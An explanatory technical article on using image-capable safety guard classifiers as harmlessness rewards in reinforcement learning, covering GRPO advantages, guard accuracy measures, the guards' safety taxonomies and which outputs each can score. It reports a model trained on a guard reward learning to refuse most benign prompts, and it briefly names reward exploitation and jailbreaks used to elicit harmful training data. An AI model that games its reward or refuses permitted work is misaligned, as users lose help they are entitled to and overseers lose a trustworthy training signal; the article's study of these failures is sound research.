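# Multimodal safety guard classifiers as harmlessness rewards in reinforcement learning

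## What is a guard classifier, and what changes when it is used as a reward?

A guard classifier, or guard, is a machine-learning model that labels a prompt, a response or an image as safe or unsafe under a written safety policy. Developers place guards around vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, and around image generators, to block harmful material before anyone sees it. LlavaGuard, Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision and Google's ShieldGemma 2 are guards that accept images. A guard's verdict can also serve as a score during training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to produce more of whatever scores well, and a guard can supply a harmlessness reward, the part of the score that is higher for outputs judged safe.

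### A photo, a question and a verdict

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a real person and asks the VLM if it knows who the person is, and the VLM answers with a name. The guard receives the photograph, the question, the answer and a numbered list of prohibited categories. It returns "unsafe" and, on a new line, the category violated, in this case privacy. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, trained their guard to label such an answer unsafe whether or not the name is correct.

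Prompt classification judges what the user sent, and response classification judges what the model answered. *GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) defines the guard as a single function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a label for each. Prompt classification can be harder. Chi and colleagues give the example of a photo of several objects with the question "how do I buy this". Whether the prompt is safe depends on which object the user means, and sometimes nobody can tell. They recommend response classification in such cases.

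The verdict also depends on the rules in force. A medical education service may allow nudity that a family platform blocks. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 265 images, each paired with several sets of rules. Of these images, 262 are safe under some of those sets and unsafe under others. A guard used as a reward therefore rewards compliance with one particular set of rules.

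The labels "safe" and "unsafe" leave out information needed to choose a good response. In an example from *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a user asks where the elevator is, and the attached image shows flames and smoke. Giving directions to the elevator is dangerous, but a flat refusal leaves the person without help. The right answer is to warn them and direct them to a safe way out. The paper replaces the two labels with four actions (allow, warn, review, refuse), partly because "unsafe" does not distinguish a hazard visible in the image from a condition that someone still needs to check.

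### Learning from a score

Supervised training gives a model answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a scorer gives each one a number, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The scorer can be a person, a rule or another model. Here, "the trained model" means the model whose weights change. Papers call it "the policy", which is easy to confuse with a safety policy. A rollout is one output sampled from the trained model for a given prompt.

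Recent work on VLM safety often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, comparable in size to the model being trained, to predict how well an output should score. GRPO drops that network and compares each output's score with the scores of other outputs for the same prompt.

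For each prompt, the trained model produces a group of *G* rollouts. The scorer assigns each one a reward, *r*. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the rollout's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

Here μ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. The small constant δ, which some versions of the formula omit, prevents division by zero. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on the update rule, explains that an advantage is positive when the rollout scored above its group's mean and negative when it scored below. The algorithm then raises the probability of every token (word or word fragment) in rollouts with positive advantages and lowers it in those with negative advantages. In *DeepSeekMath*'s basic version, all tokens of a rollout share one advantage, so a single bad sentence can lower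 the probability of the whole answer. The algorithm limits the change by clipping the gain from any large shift in a token's probability and by applying a penalty that grows as the trained model drifts from a reference copy. It then repeats the process with new rollouts.

If a guard labeled three of four answers to one prompt safe and one unsafe, the rewards might be 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean would be 0.75 and their standard deviation 0.433, so each safe answer would get an advantage of about +0.58 and the unsafe one about −1.73. Some software divides the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation, which makes it 0.5 and changes the advantages to +0.5 and −1.5.

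If the verdicts had split two and two, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. A lone unsafe answer is thus penalized more than each of two unsafe answers, although the guard gave all of them the same zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of GRPO, because when rewards vary little within a group, dividing by their small standard deviation makes the advantages large. Some variants leave out the division. According to the textbook, this puts less weight on prompts where a few answers succeed and the rest fail, which may be valuable to learn from. If all four verdicts agree, every advantage is zero.

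GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only differences within a group matter. Prompt classification is therefore useless as a reward, since every rollout in a group answers the same prompt and would get the same label. A scorer that rates every answer 0.1 too high does no harm unless the developer also wants to keep the rate of some behaviour under a fixed limit. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) set such a limit with a small VLM. The scorer ranked harmful answers well, but on harmless requests its average refusal probability was 0.18, while the labelled refusal rate was 0.02. As a result, the mechanism that enforced the limit treated the model as refusing too often and kept pushing it to refuse less.

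### Measuring a guard

The usual measures of a guard's accuracy come from four counts. In this invented test, a guard judges 1,000 responses, 200 of which are actually unsafe.

| | Guard returns "unsafe" | Guard returns "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe responses | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, here 180 of 220, or 82%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.86. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall (90%) and the share of safe items that the guard lets through (95%), here 92.5%. A guard that labeled every item safe would be right 80% of the time on this test, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

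Precision and F1 depend on how common unsafe items are. If the same guard is run on the same 800 safe responses but only 20 unsafe ones, it flags 18 of the unsafe responses and still flags 40 safe ones. Precision drops to 31% and F1 to 0.46, while recall, false positive rate and balanced accuracy do not change. When a guard is used as a reward, successful training makes unsafe outputs rare, so an F1 score from a benchmark full of unsafe material is a poor guide to the later stages of a run. Chi and colleagues report precision, recall, F1 and the false positive rate. Liu and colleagues evaluate with F1, and a reader cannot recover recall and the false positive rate from F1 alone.

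### From filter to reward

A filter makes one decision about an output it did not influence. If it misses a harmful answer, that answer gets through, but the model that wrote it does not change.

Training computes a reward many times and uses it to update the model. Han's small run took 4 rollouts for each of 8 prompts at each of 80 steps, so it had 2,560 answers to score. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question from a set of about 144,000 questions, so one pass through the set would need about 9 million scores. Each round of scores changes the model that writes the next round's outputs, moving it towards whatever the scorer rates highly. That includes outputs that score well without being better, a problem called reward exploitation.

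A guard used as a reward may also have to score outputs unlike those its makers tested it on. *DeepSeekMath* warns that an old reward model may no longer suit the model being trained once that model has changed, and describes a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on new outputs mixed with 10% of older data. An off-the-shelf guard stays fixed during training unless developers add a similar retraining step.

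The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes using a text-only guard as a reward to train Qwen3-4B, a language model that can answer directly or reason first. The reward was 1 if the guard labelled both the reasoning and the final answer safe, and 0 otherwise. An intermediate label, "controversial", counted as not safe. The training prompts all came from harmful categories, and the algorithm was related to GRPO. The developers measured safety with two other models to avoid evaluating the model with the same guard used to train it.

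In direct-answer mode, the share of safe responses rose from 64.7% to 100% according to WildGuard, one of the two outside judges. The refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. If the refusal rate covers the whole set, refusing every harmful prompt would bring it to only 90.5%, so the model must also have refused at least 135 of the 210 benign prompts.

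This can happen even if the guard makes no mistakes. A refusal is a safe response, so a filter should let it through. But the reward did not measure usefulness, so the model could easily earn it by refusing everything. The developers added a second reward that used another model to score helpfulness and capped the score at −5 for a refusal and −10 for an unsafe response. Refusals then fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still rated 98.1% of responses safe, but the other judge, a larger Qwen model, rated only 86.5% safe. The two judges had agreed almost exactly on the model that refused nearly everything, but their disagreement here makes it less clear how safe the more helpful model is.

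### Verdicts, stored labels and guards in training

In the Qwen3Guard experiment, the guard judged newly written answers, and its verdicts served as the reward for training a different model. Papers that mention both guards and reinforcement learning often don't use a guard's verdicts this way.

*GuardReasoner-VL* uses reinforcement learning to train the guard itself. The guard writes out its reasoning, then labels a prompt and a response. The basic reward gives half a point for each label that matches the dataset's, if the output has the required format. He and colleagues also train a guard partly by reinforcement learning. Their guard writes three short notes before deciding, and the second stage of training samples two replacements for one note and favours the one that better supports the correct labels. Reinforcement learning improves the guard in both cases, but neither result shows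 what happens to an assistant trained on that guard's verdicts.

The labels in a guard's dataset can also supply a reward without the guard itself. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the safe and unsafe labels in the LlavaGuard training set as the reward in GRPO, training another guard to decide whether an image complies with a given policy. Because the LlavaGuard model judged nothing in this run, the result is not evidence about using its verdicts as a reward.

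Stored labels work for training a guard because each image in the dataset already has a label, and the reward checks whether the guard's output matches it. An assistant's newly written answer or a newly generated image has no label. *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) partly works around this for VLMs. GPT-5 tagged about 3,000 image-and-text pairs as safe or unsafe, with separate tags for the image, the text and the two combined. The reward checks whether the trained model states the right tags, and whether it then refuses the unsafe requests and answers the safe ones. It identifies refusals with a list of words such as "sorry" and "cannot". It doesn't check what the answer contains, so under the published rules a harmful answer to a request tagged safe would not lower the model's reward.

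A guard that classifies responses or generated images could fill that gap, because it can score an output that nobody has labelled. But no published training run appears to take its reward from LlavaGuard, Llama Guard 3 Vision or ShieldGemma 2. The evidence on how they would perform as rewards comes from runs with similar classifiers and from calculations based on their measured accuracy.

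## What do LlavaGuard, Llama Guard 3 Vision and ShieldGemma 2 judge, and by what rules?

LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 judge an image on its own, while Llama Guard 3 Vision judges a message in a conversation that includes an image. All three are VLMs fine-tuned on labelled examples to give safety verdicts. They receive the safety policy as text in the prompt, so a developer can change the rules by editing that text, without retraining the model. How closely a guard follows the edited rules depends on its training examples, which differ a good deal between the three.

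### LlavaGuard

LlavaGuard comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt and partner institutes. In *LLAVAGUARD*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) describe two sizes, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both are built on LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM. The team also trained QwenGuard 3B and 7B from Qwen2.5-VL. An earlier workshop version by Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) came in 7B and 13B sizes, so "LlavaGuard 7B" in other papers can mean either 7B model.

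The guard takes one image and the full text of the policy. The default policy has nine categories, O1 to O9, and a tenth label, "NA", for images that raise no safety concern. Each category has a list of things the content "should not" do and a list of things it "can" do. In shortened form:

| Category | Should not | Can |
|---|---|---|
| O1 Hate, humiliation, harassment | Demean people for characteristics such as race, religion or disability, or encourage discrimination | Teach about discrimination or discuss historical cases |
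| O2 Violence, harm or cruelty | Show people planning or engaging in violence, or encourage it | Teach about violence or discuss historical cases |
| O3 Sexual content | Be sexually explicit | Show affection or support sex education |
| O4 Nudity | Show genitalia (the list includes an exposed breast) or explicit nudity | Show artistic nudity without visible genitalia, or teach about the body |
| O5 Criminal planning | Show people planning or committing crimes such as theft or kidnapping, or encourage crime | Explain crime or its prevention without giving a roadmap |
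| O6 Weapons or substance abuse | Show illegal weapons with intent to promote harm, show illegal drug use, or promote tobacco, alcohol or cannabis | Show weapons in a legal and safe setting, or give facts about legal drugs |
| O7 Self-harm | Encourage, romanticise or condone self-harm or suicide | Give statistics or point to help |
| O8 Animal cruelty | Show explicit cruelty, or encourage or condone it | Give general information about animal cruelty |
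| O9 Disasters or emergencies | Show people who died or came to harm in a disaster, or the exploitation of victims | Report the news respectfully or teach the facts |

Helff and colleagues adapted existing categories that were written for text and added some for images, such as disasters. Some of the permissions still read as if they were written for text. "Discussions on firearm ownership" and guidance on sexual health are hard to recognise in a photograph without a caption.

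The rules can be stricter in practice than their headings suggest. In the training data, a photo of a person holding a bottle of alcohol is rated unsafe, with the explanation that it promotes drinking. An image of a soldier with a rifle is rated safe, with the explanation that nothing in the scene suggests illegal weapons or intent to harm. A developer who used the default policy to reward an image generator would discourage at least some ordinary pictures of people drinking.

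Developers can edit the policy by moving a line from the "should not" list to the "can" list, or by declaring a whole category "non-violating". Helff and colleagues illustrate the second kind of edit with a photograph of the burning World Trade Center on September 11, 2001. Under the default policy, LlavaGuard assigns the image to category O9 and rates it unsafe. If developers declare O9 non-violating, LlavaGuard still assigns the image to O9 but rates it safe.

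It learned to do this from examples the paper calls policy exceptions. The researchers took an image labelled unsafe, rewrote the policy to allow the category the image violated, and changed the label to safe. They also made versions that allowed up to three unrelated categories and kept the unsafe label. A model trained on both kinds has to check which category the policy permits, because neither a bad-looking picture nor the presence of an exception is enough to determine the label.

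The images came from the Socio-Moral Image Database, a research collection mostly of violence and hate, and from Google and Bing searches that filled the gaps. The authors labelled every image themselves and settled borderline cases by discussion. They describe the annotators as all male, White and between 20 and 40 years old. They used four grades (highly unsafe, moderately unsafe, barely safe and generally safe), which are merged into the two ratings.

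The dataset holds 5,466 samples, of which 3,242 are safe and 2,224 unsafe. Each sample pairs an image with a version of the policy, so the same image can appear in several samples. The published counts are consistent with 2,686 safe images appearing once each and 556 unsafe images appearing five times each. Of the five samples for each unsafe image, one uses the default policy, three use policies that allow only unrelated categories, and one uses a policy that allows the violated category, so it is labeled "safe".

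If that reading is right, the dataset has only 131 different unsafe images for weapons or substance abuse, 26 for nudity and 22 for self-harm. The test set uses ten unsafe images from each category, which leaves at most 12 different unsafe self-harm images for training LlavaGuard. Any other ability to recognize such images comes from its base VLM. Helff and colleagues report a minimum of 100 images per category, but self-harm reaches that number only if repeats are counted.

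The dataset is split into 4,571 training, 71 validation and 824 test samples, and no test image appears in training. The researchers repeated some unsafe samples to balance them with the safe ones, which brought the training set to 5,592 samples.

LlavaGuard outputs a short JSON record with a rating ("Safe" or "Unsafe"), a category and a written rationale. An image can be assigned to a category and still be rated safe. When Helff and colleagues ran the guard on the 1.3 million photographs in ImageNet, it assigned about 105,000 of them to one of the nine categories but rated only about 20,000 unsafe. A reward has to be based on the rating, because one based on the category would also penalize harmless images that touch on a listed subject.

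LlavaGuard's rationales call for some caution. The researchers wrote the labels, but a larger model, Llava-34B, wrote the training explanations. For images under the default policy, it received the rating and category and wrote only the justification. For policy exceptions, it described the image, and the researchers appended a standard sentence saying that the policy allows this category. GPT-4o gave these guided explanations an average score of 9.1 out of 10, compared with 3.8 for explanations written without the answer. Helff and colleagues argue that training on good explanations teaches the guard the right reasoning, but LlavaGuard outputs its rating before its explanation, so the explanation it writes cannot affect that rating. GuardReasoner-VL, by contrast, reasons before it decides.

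The Hugging Face account that publishes LlavaGuard's weights, AIML-TUDA, provides example code that generates the record at a temperature of 0.2. This setting makes word choice slightly random, so the same image could occasionally get a different rating on a second run. A developer who wanted repeatable rewards could set the temperature to zero. They could also stop the output after the rating instead of waiting for an explanation of up to several hundred tokens.

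### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Meta built Llama Guard 3 Vision on its 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision model. The guard's prompt contains the list of prohibited categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation with its image, and the required output format. The conversation can run over several turns, but the instruction is to judge only the last message. Meta tells developers to leave out the assistant's reply when judging a user's message, but they must include both when judging the reply because the user's message provides context.

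The 13 hazards follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an organisation that publishes AI benchmarks. Chi and colleagues define them as kinds of response:

| Hazard | A response is unsafe if it |
|---|---|
| S1 Violent crimes | Enables, encourages or endorses unlawful violence against people or animals |
| S2 Non-violent crimes | Does the same for offences such as fraud, theft, drug making, hacking or threats |
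| S3 Sex-related crimes | Does the same for sex trafficking, sexual assault, sexual harassment or prostitution |
| S4 Child sexual exploitation | Contains, describes or encourages the sexual abuse of children |
| S5 Defamation | Is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation |
| S6 Specialized advice | Gives specialised financial, medical or legal advice, or presents something dangerous as safe |
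| S7 Privacy | Contains sensitive, nonpublic information that could undermine someone's security |
| S8 Intellectual property | May violate someone else's intellectual property rights |
| S9 Indiscriminate weapons | Helps or encourages the making of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or large explosive weapons |
| S10 Hate | Demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race, disability or religion |
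| S11 Suicide and self-harm | Enables, encourages or endorses self-harm, including disordered eating |
| S12 Sexual content | Contains erotica |
| S13 Elections | Gives false information about electoral systems or about how, when or where to vote |

Most of these definitions depend on what the answer does for the reader. If a user uploads a photograph of a street fight and the VLM describes it accurately, the description breaks none of the 13 rules, but LlavaGuard's O2 covers the photograph itself.

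Some hazards also depend on facts that the conversation may not contain. Recognising defamation requires knowing that a claim is false, and recognising election misinformation requires knowing the local voting rules. The guard receives only the conversation, the image and the policy, so it must rely on what its base model learned for any other facts.

Under S6 as written, specialised medical advice is unsafe even when it is correct, so a guard that applied S6 perfectly would still penalise a VLM for giving a sound answer about a rash in a photo. A developer training a medical assistant would want to remove or rewrite that category.

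The rule against naming people in photographs is harder to edit. Chi and colleagues added it for the image version, and it covers recognition from any visual clue. But the definition of S7 covers sensitive, nonpublic information, and the longer category text that Meta supplies for prompts refers to private individuals. Neither mentions naming a celebrity. The guard learned that rule from its training labels, so it is unclear whether editing the policy text would switch it off.

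Meta's prompt text also differs from the paper in other ways. It extends S12 beyond erotica to include depictions of nude adults, and it classifies negative stereotypes as hate. Meta also lists a fourteenth category, abuse of code interpreters (tools that let a model run programs), but leaves it out of the default list. The vision guard's training taxonomy ends at S13.

To build the training data, Meta collected human-written prompts paired with images. It then had its own Llama models write acceptable replies, and used jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) to get them to write harmful ones. A human or Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger Meta model, labelled each sample. Meta also added text-only examples from Llama Guard 3's training set and attached dummy images to them. The final dataset has 22,500 examples for prompt classification and 40,034 for response classification,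 each with a single image.

When training Llama Guard 3 Vision, Chi and colleagues left out a random number of categories from the policy and shuffled the numbering of the rest. The shuffling stops the guard from memorising that "S10" always means hate. The omissions should teach it to use only the categories listed. However, the researchers left out only categories that the example did not violate, so the omissions never changed the correct answer. LlavaGuard's policy exceptions include cases where permitting the content changes the verdict, but Chi and colleagues describe no equivalent. A developer who deletes a category from Llama Guard 3 Vision's prompt should therefore test whether the guard stops flagging it.

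The verdict comes with no explanation and no grade of severity, only category codes such as "S1,S2" when it is "unsafe".

### ShieldGemma 2

*ShieldGemma 2* (Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2025) is Google's 4-billion-parameter guard, fine-tuned from the instruction-following version of Gemma 3, Google's open VLM. It takes one image and a prompt containing one policy, and it must begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" to indicate whether the image violates that policy.

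ShieldGemma 2 comes with three policies. The sexual policy forbids explicit or graphic sexual acts, including pornography and erotic nudity. The danger policy forbids content that facilitates or encourages activities that could cause real-world harm. Its examples are bomb-making, the promotion of terrorism and instructions for suicide. The violence policy forbids shocking, sensational or gratuitous violence, such as excessive gore, extreme injury or the moment of death.

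These rules are short and, unlike LlavaGuard's, list no permitted exceptions. The prompt also tells the guard to follow the policy's wording without adding its own interpretation. Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, its official description of the guard, warns that the results are highly sensitive to that wording. Users can write their own policy, but Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the guard only for the three harms.

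Much of ShieldGemma 2's training material is synthetic. For each policy, Google's software built branching lists of topics, settings, regions and image styles, then combined entries from them into image descriptions. For example, it combined terrorism, firearms, social media, Africa and pointillism into a description of a pointillist painting of a gunman firing into a market in Marrakech. Google's Imagen models then generated about 10,000 images per policy from these descriptions.

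The natural images came from WebLI, a Google collection of around 10 billion captioned web images. Zeng and colleagues drew a large random sample, ran a text safety classifier on the captions, and kept the images whose captions had more than a 10% estimated chance of violating at least one policy. They then picked 120,000 of these at random. A disturbing image with a harmless caption was therefore unlikely to be included.

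They also looked for borderline cases. ShieldGemma 1, the earlier text-only guard, and a much larger judge based on Google's Gemini both assessed descriptions of possible images. They then generated new training images from the descriptions on which the two models disagreed.

Gemini 2 Flash, another Google model, labelled ShieldGemma 2's training data. Its instructions contained the policies and a few worked examples, and they broke the decision into a tree of smaller questions. This saved the cost of large-scale human labelling and makes new policies quick to add, but ShieldGemma 2 learned to apply the policies as Gemini did. According to Google's model card, people also labelled images and checked for cases that the guard missed, but a consistent mistake by Gemini could still have passed into the guard.

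For half of the training examples, the guard had to produce only "Yes" or "No". For the other half, it had to produce a JSON record with the label and a short rationale, which Zeng and colleagues included to improve its reasoning. In normal use, the guard writes no rationale, and software computes a score from its probabilities for "Yes" and "No".

### How ShieldGemma 2 computes its score

Zeng and colleagues took the formula over from ShieldGemma 1:

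$$s = \frac{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \alpha}{\exp(LL(\text{Yes})/T) + \exp(LL(\text{No})/T) + 2\alpha}$$

LL(Yes) and LL(No) are log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities that the guard assigns to "Yes" and "No" as its answer. *T* and α are settings. If *T* is 1 and α is 0, the formula becomes the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The division is needed because the guard also gives some probability to other words.

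These invented cases show the effect of the settings:

| P(Yes) | P(No) | *T* | α | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 0.80 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.008 | 0.0015 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.008 | 0.0015 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.52 |

A temperature *T* above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. When α is zero, changing *T* changes the gap between two images' scores but not which image scores higher.

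α adds the same small amount to both answers, which also pulls the score towards 0.5. The pull is strongest when the guard gave little probability to either word. In the last two rows of the table, "Yes" is still about five times as likely as "No", but together they account for less than 1% of the probability. With α at zero the score is a confident 0.84 all the same. With α at 0.1 it drops to 0.52, which better reflects a guard that was about to say something else. α also narrows the range. At *T* = 1 and α = 0.1, even a guard that is certain of "Yes" scores only 0.92.

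A high score means a violation, so a harmlessness reward would have to reverse it, for instance by using 1 − *s*. ShieldGemma 2 scores each policy separately, so checking all three default policies takes three questions, and the developer has to decide how to combine the three scores. The image and most of the prompt stay the same across questions, so Zeng and colleagues recommend storing the computation for the shared part.

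### Where the taxonomies overlap

The comparison below uses the default rules. "Not named" means no category or example mentions the harm, although a broadly worded rule might still cover some cases.

| Harm | LlavaGuard | Llama Guard 3 Vision | ShieldGemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | O3 | S12 | Sexual |
| Violence | O2 | S1, if the message promotes it | Violence, if gratuitous |
| Animal cruelty | O8 | S1 | Violence |
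| Self-harm | O7 | S11 | Danger |
| Firearms and explosives | O6 | S2, S9 | Danger |
| Non-sexual nudity | O4 | S12, in Meta's prompt text | Not named |
| Hate | O1 | S10 | Not named |
| Theft, fraud and similar crimes | O5 | S2 | Not named |
| Illegal drugs | O6 | S2 | Not named |
| Promotion of tobacco or alcohol | O6 | Not named | Not named |
| Disaster victims | O9 | Not named | Only extreme injury or death |
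| Extreme injury from any cause | Only in disasters or violence | Not named | Violence |
| Child sexual exploitation | Not named | S4 | Not named |
| Sex trafficking and harassment | Not named | S3 | Not named |
| Chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | Not named | S9 | Not named |
| Defamation | Not named | S5 | Not named |
| Specialised advice | Not named | S6 | Not named |
| Privacy | Not named | S7 | Not named |
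| Intellectual property | Not named | S8 | Not named |
| False election information | Not named | S13 | Not named |

Eight of the twenty harms appear only in Llama Guard 3 Vision's rules. Several, such as defamation and specialised advice, are mainly things a person or a chatbot says, though some of the eight can be just as serious in pictures. A convincing fake photograph of a politician taking a bribe could destroy the politician's reputation, but neither LlavaGuard nor ShieldGemma 2 has a default rule on defamation or privacy. LlavaGuard might flag the picture because it shows a crime, but the same rule would count against a real photograph of a bribe. A fake that showed something embarrassing but legal would probably pass.

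LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 have no separate category for child sexual exploitation, but an explicit image of a child still breaks their sexual-content rules. Their default output does not distinguish it from an explicit image of adults, so a developer who wanted the reward to treat it as far worse would need another classifier.

Two guards can correctly give different verdicts on the same image, even in a category they share, because their rules differ. A bloodless fist fight violates LlavaGuard's rule against people engaging in violence, but it may not be gratuitous enough to violate ShieldGemma 2's. Zeng and colleagues had to account for such differences when they tested ShieldGemma 2 on UnsafeBench, a set of about 10,000 images with labels for 11 kinds of unsafe content. They selected test images of sexual content, violence and self-harm and relabelled them under Google's policies. So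 few violations of the danger and violence policies remained that they reported false positive rates for those two policies instead of F1.

### Llama Guard 4

Llama Guard 4, Meta's successor to Llama Guard 3 Vision, is a single 12-billion-parameter model that covers more kinds of input. For Llama Guard 3, Meta directs developers to separate models, with 8 billion or 1 billion parameters, for text-only conversations. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 4 on prompts containing text, images or video, and on responses in text-only and image-based conversations. On the image-based responses, Llama Guard 4's average F1 was 43%, compared with 63% for the 7B version of GuardReasoner-VL.

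## Which kinds of model output can each guard score?

A guard can rank a group of rollouts only if they differ in something that the guard receives. When developers train a VLM, the rollouts are different answers to the same image and question. LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 receive the image but not the answers, so they cannot rank them. Llama Guard 3 Vision receives both. When developers train an image generator, each rollout is a new image, so LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 can score every rollout. Llama Guard 3 Vision is poorly suited to this.

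### Four answers to one photo

Suppose a user uploads a photo of a locked bicycle and asks "How do I get this open?", the VLM in training writes four answers, and every guard applies its default rules correctly. An answer gets a reward of 1 if the guard labels it "safe" and 0 if it labels it "unsafe". For ShieldGemma 2, the reward is instead one minus its violation score.

| Answer | LlavaGuard | ShieldGemma 2 | Llama Guard 3 Vision |
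|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a locksmith | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Explains how to order a new key | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Explains how to cut the lock unnoticed | 1 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Declines to help | 1 | 0.97 | 1 |

LlavaGuard gives all four answers a score of 1, so every advantage is zero. ShieldGemma 2 uses a finer scale, but it gives all four answers 0.97, so the advantages are also zero. If the photo broke the rules, all four scores would be low but still equal, and the advantages would still be zero. With Llama Guard 3 Vision's scores, the answer that helps a thief gets an advantage of −1.73 and the other three get +0.58 each.

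*On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls a prompt whose rollouts all earn the same reward a "zero-variance prompt". An image-only score makes every prompt zero-variance, and the usual remedies don't fix this. Omitting the division by the standard deviation does not create an advantage where the rewards are identical, as *Where Groups Split* (2026) points out. Some training systems discard a group with identical rewards and draw another, but here they would discard every group. Proximal Policy Optimization has the same problem because it subtracts a predicted score, and a network that receives the image can learn to predict an image-only score almost exactly.

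Adding the image score to another reward doesn't help either. If *h* is a helpfulness score for each answer and *g* is the guard's score for the shared image, then

$$(h_i + g) - \operatorname{mean}(h_1 + g, \ldots, h_G + g) = h_i - \operatorname{mean}(h_1, \ldots, h_G)$$

The image score cancels and the standard deviation stays the same, so a developer could log a safety reward throughout the run while training the VLM on helpfulness alone.

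Random variation in the guard's output can also add noise to the reward. If software calls LlavaGuard separately for each rollout at temperature 0.2, as in its example code, it might label the same borderline photo "safe" three times and "unsafe" once. GRPO would then give one answer an advantage of −1.73 for reasons unrelated to its content. Calling the guard once per image avoids this.

### Images as rollouts

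An image generator produces a different picture each time it is given the same prompt, so an image guard can rank the results. Helff and colleagues used LlavaGuard to score generated images, though not for training. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator, to make ten images for each of about 1,100 prompts designed to slip past text filters. LlavaGuard rated about 20% of the 11,000 images unsafe. The ten images for one prompt would form a natural GRPO group, but a 0-or-1 reward would give the generator a training signal only if LlavaGuard rated some of the ten safe and others unsafe.

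Google recommends ShieldGemma 2 as an input filter for VLMs or an output filter for image generators. Only output filtering gives a score that varies between rollouts.

An image classifier can also score a picture before the generator has finished it. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start from random noise and remove it in steps. In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) estimate the final picture at several of these steps and score each estimate with two image classifiers, the nudity detector NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. Their algorithm can then reward a drop in the unsafe score partway through, which helps identify the steps that made the image safer. To reduce repeated classifier calls, they trained a small network to predict the combined score and kept the full classifiers for the finished image. LlavaGuard or ShieldGemma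 2 could replace those classifiers, since both need only a picture, but someone would have to check how well they judge rough estimates.

The image guards do not receive the text prompt. A picture of an empty field is safe whatever the user asked for, so training a generator only on the guards' scores does not reward it for following the prompt. Han and Lee's reward for the finished image therefore also includes scores for visual quality and for how well the image matches the prompt.

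When a prompt asks for something unsafe, rewarding images for matching it favors unsafe images. To avoid this, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, use a reward model that represents texts and images as vectors, and calculate a direction from unsafe descriptions towards safe ones. If the prompt's vector points the unsafe way, they shift it towards safety before measuring the match. Otherwise they use the original prompt.

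Llama Guard 3 Vision is a poor choice for training image generators. Meta states that the guard does not support evaluating AI-generated images, and Chi and colleagues write that it is not meant to be an image safety classifier. A developer could still place each generated image in the user's turn and run prompt classification. But the guard flagged almost none of the unsafe images in a test by Helff and colleagues, so it would probably again give the same verdict to every image in most groups.

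Meta's restriction also matters when the trained model is a VLM, because it applies to any image submitted to the guard, including those in training prompts. A developer who added synthetic images to the training set would be outside the supported use. The guard also accepts only one image at a time, which rules out questions that compare two photographs.

### An image guard as a gate

In VLM training, an image guard's verdict can still affect the result if it decides which kind of answer earns the higher reward. The guard then works as a gate, and some other method has to recognise what each answer does. One possible set of rewards, invented for illustration, is:

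| Verdict on the image | Answers normally | Answers with a warning | Declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In a group with two normal answers, one warning and one refusal, each normal answer gets an advantage of +0.90 if the guard rates the image safe. If it rates the image unsafe, each normal answer gets −0.90 and the warning gets +1.51. The image score no longer cancels because it changes the order of the answers. But one wrong verdict on the image reverses the sign of every advantage in this group.

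A gate takes little compute to run. The images in a training set don't change, so a developer can collect the gate's verdicts once, before training starts, and have people check them. Helff and colleagues report that the smaller LlavaGuard model takes 0.075 seconds per image on one A100 data-centre chip. At that speed, 3,000 images would take about four minutes.

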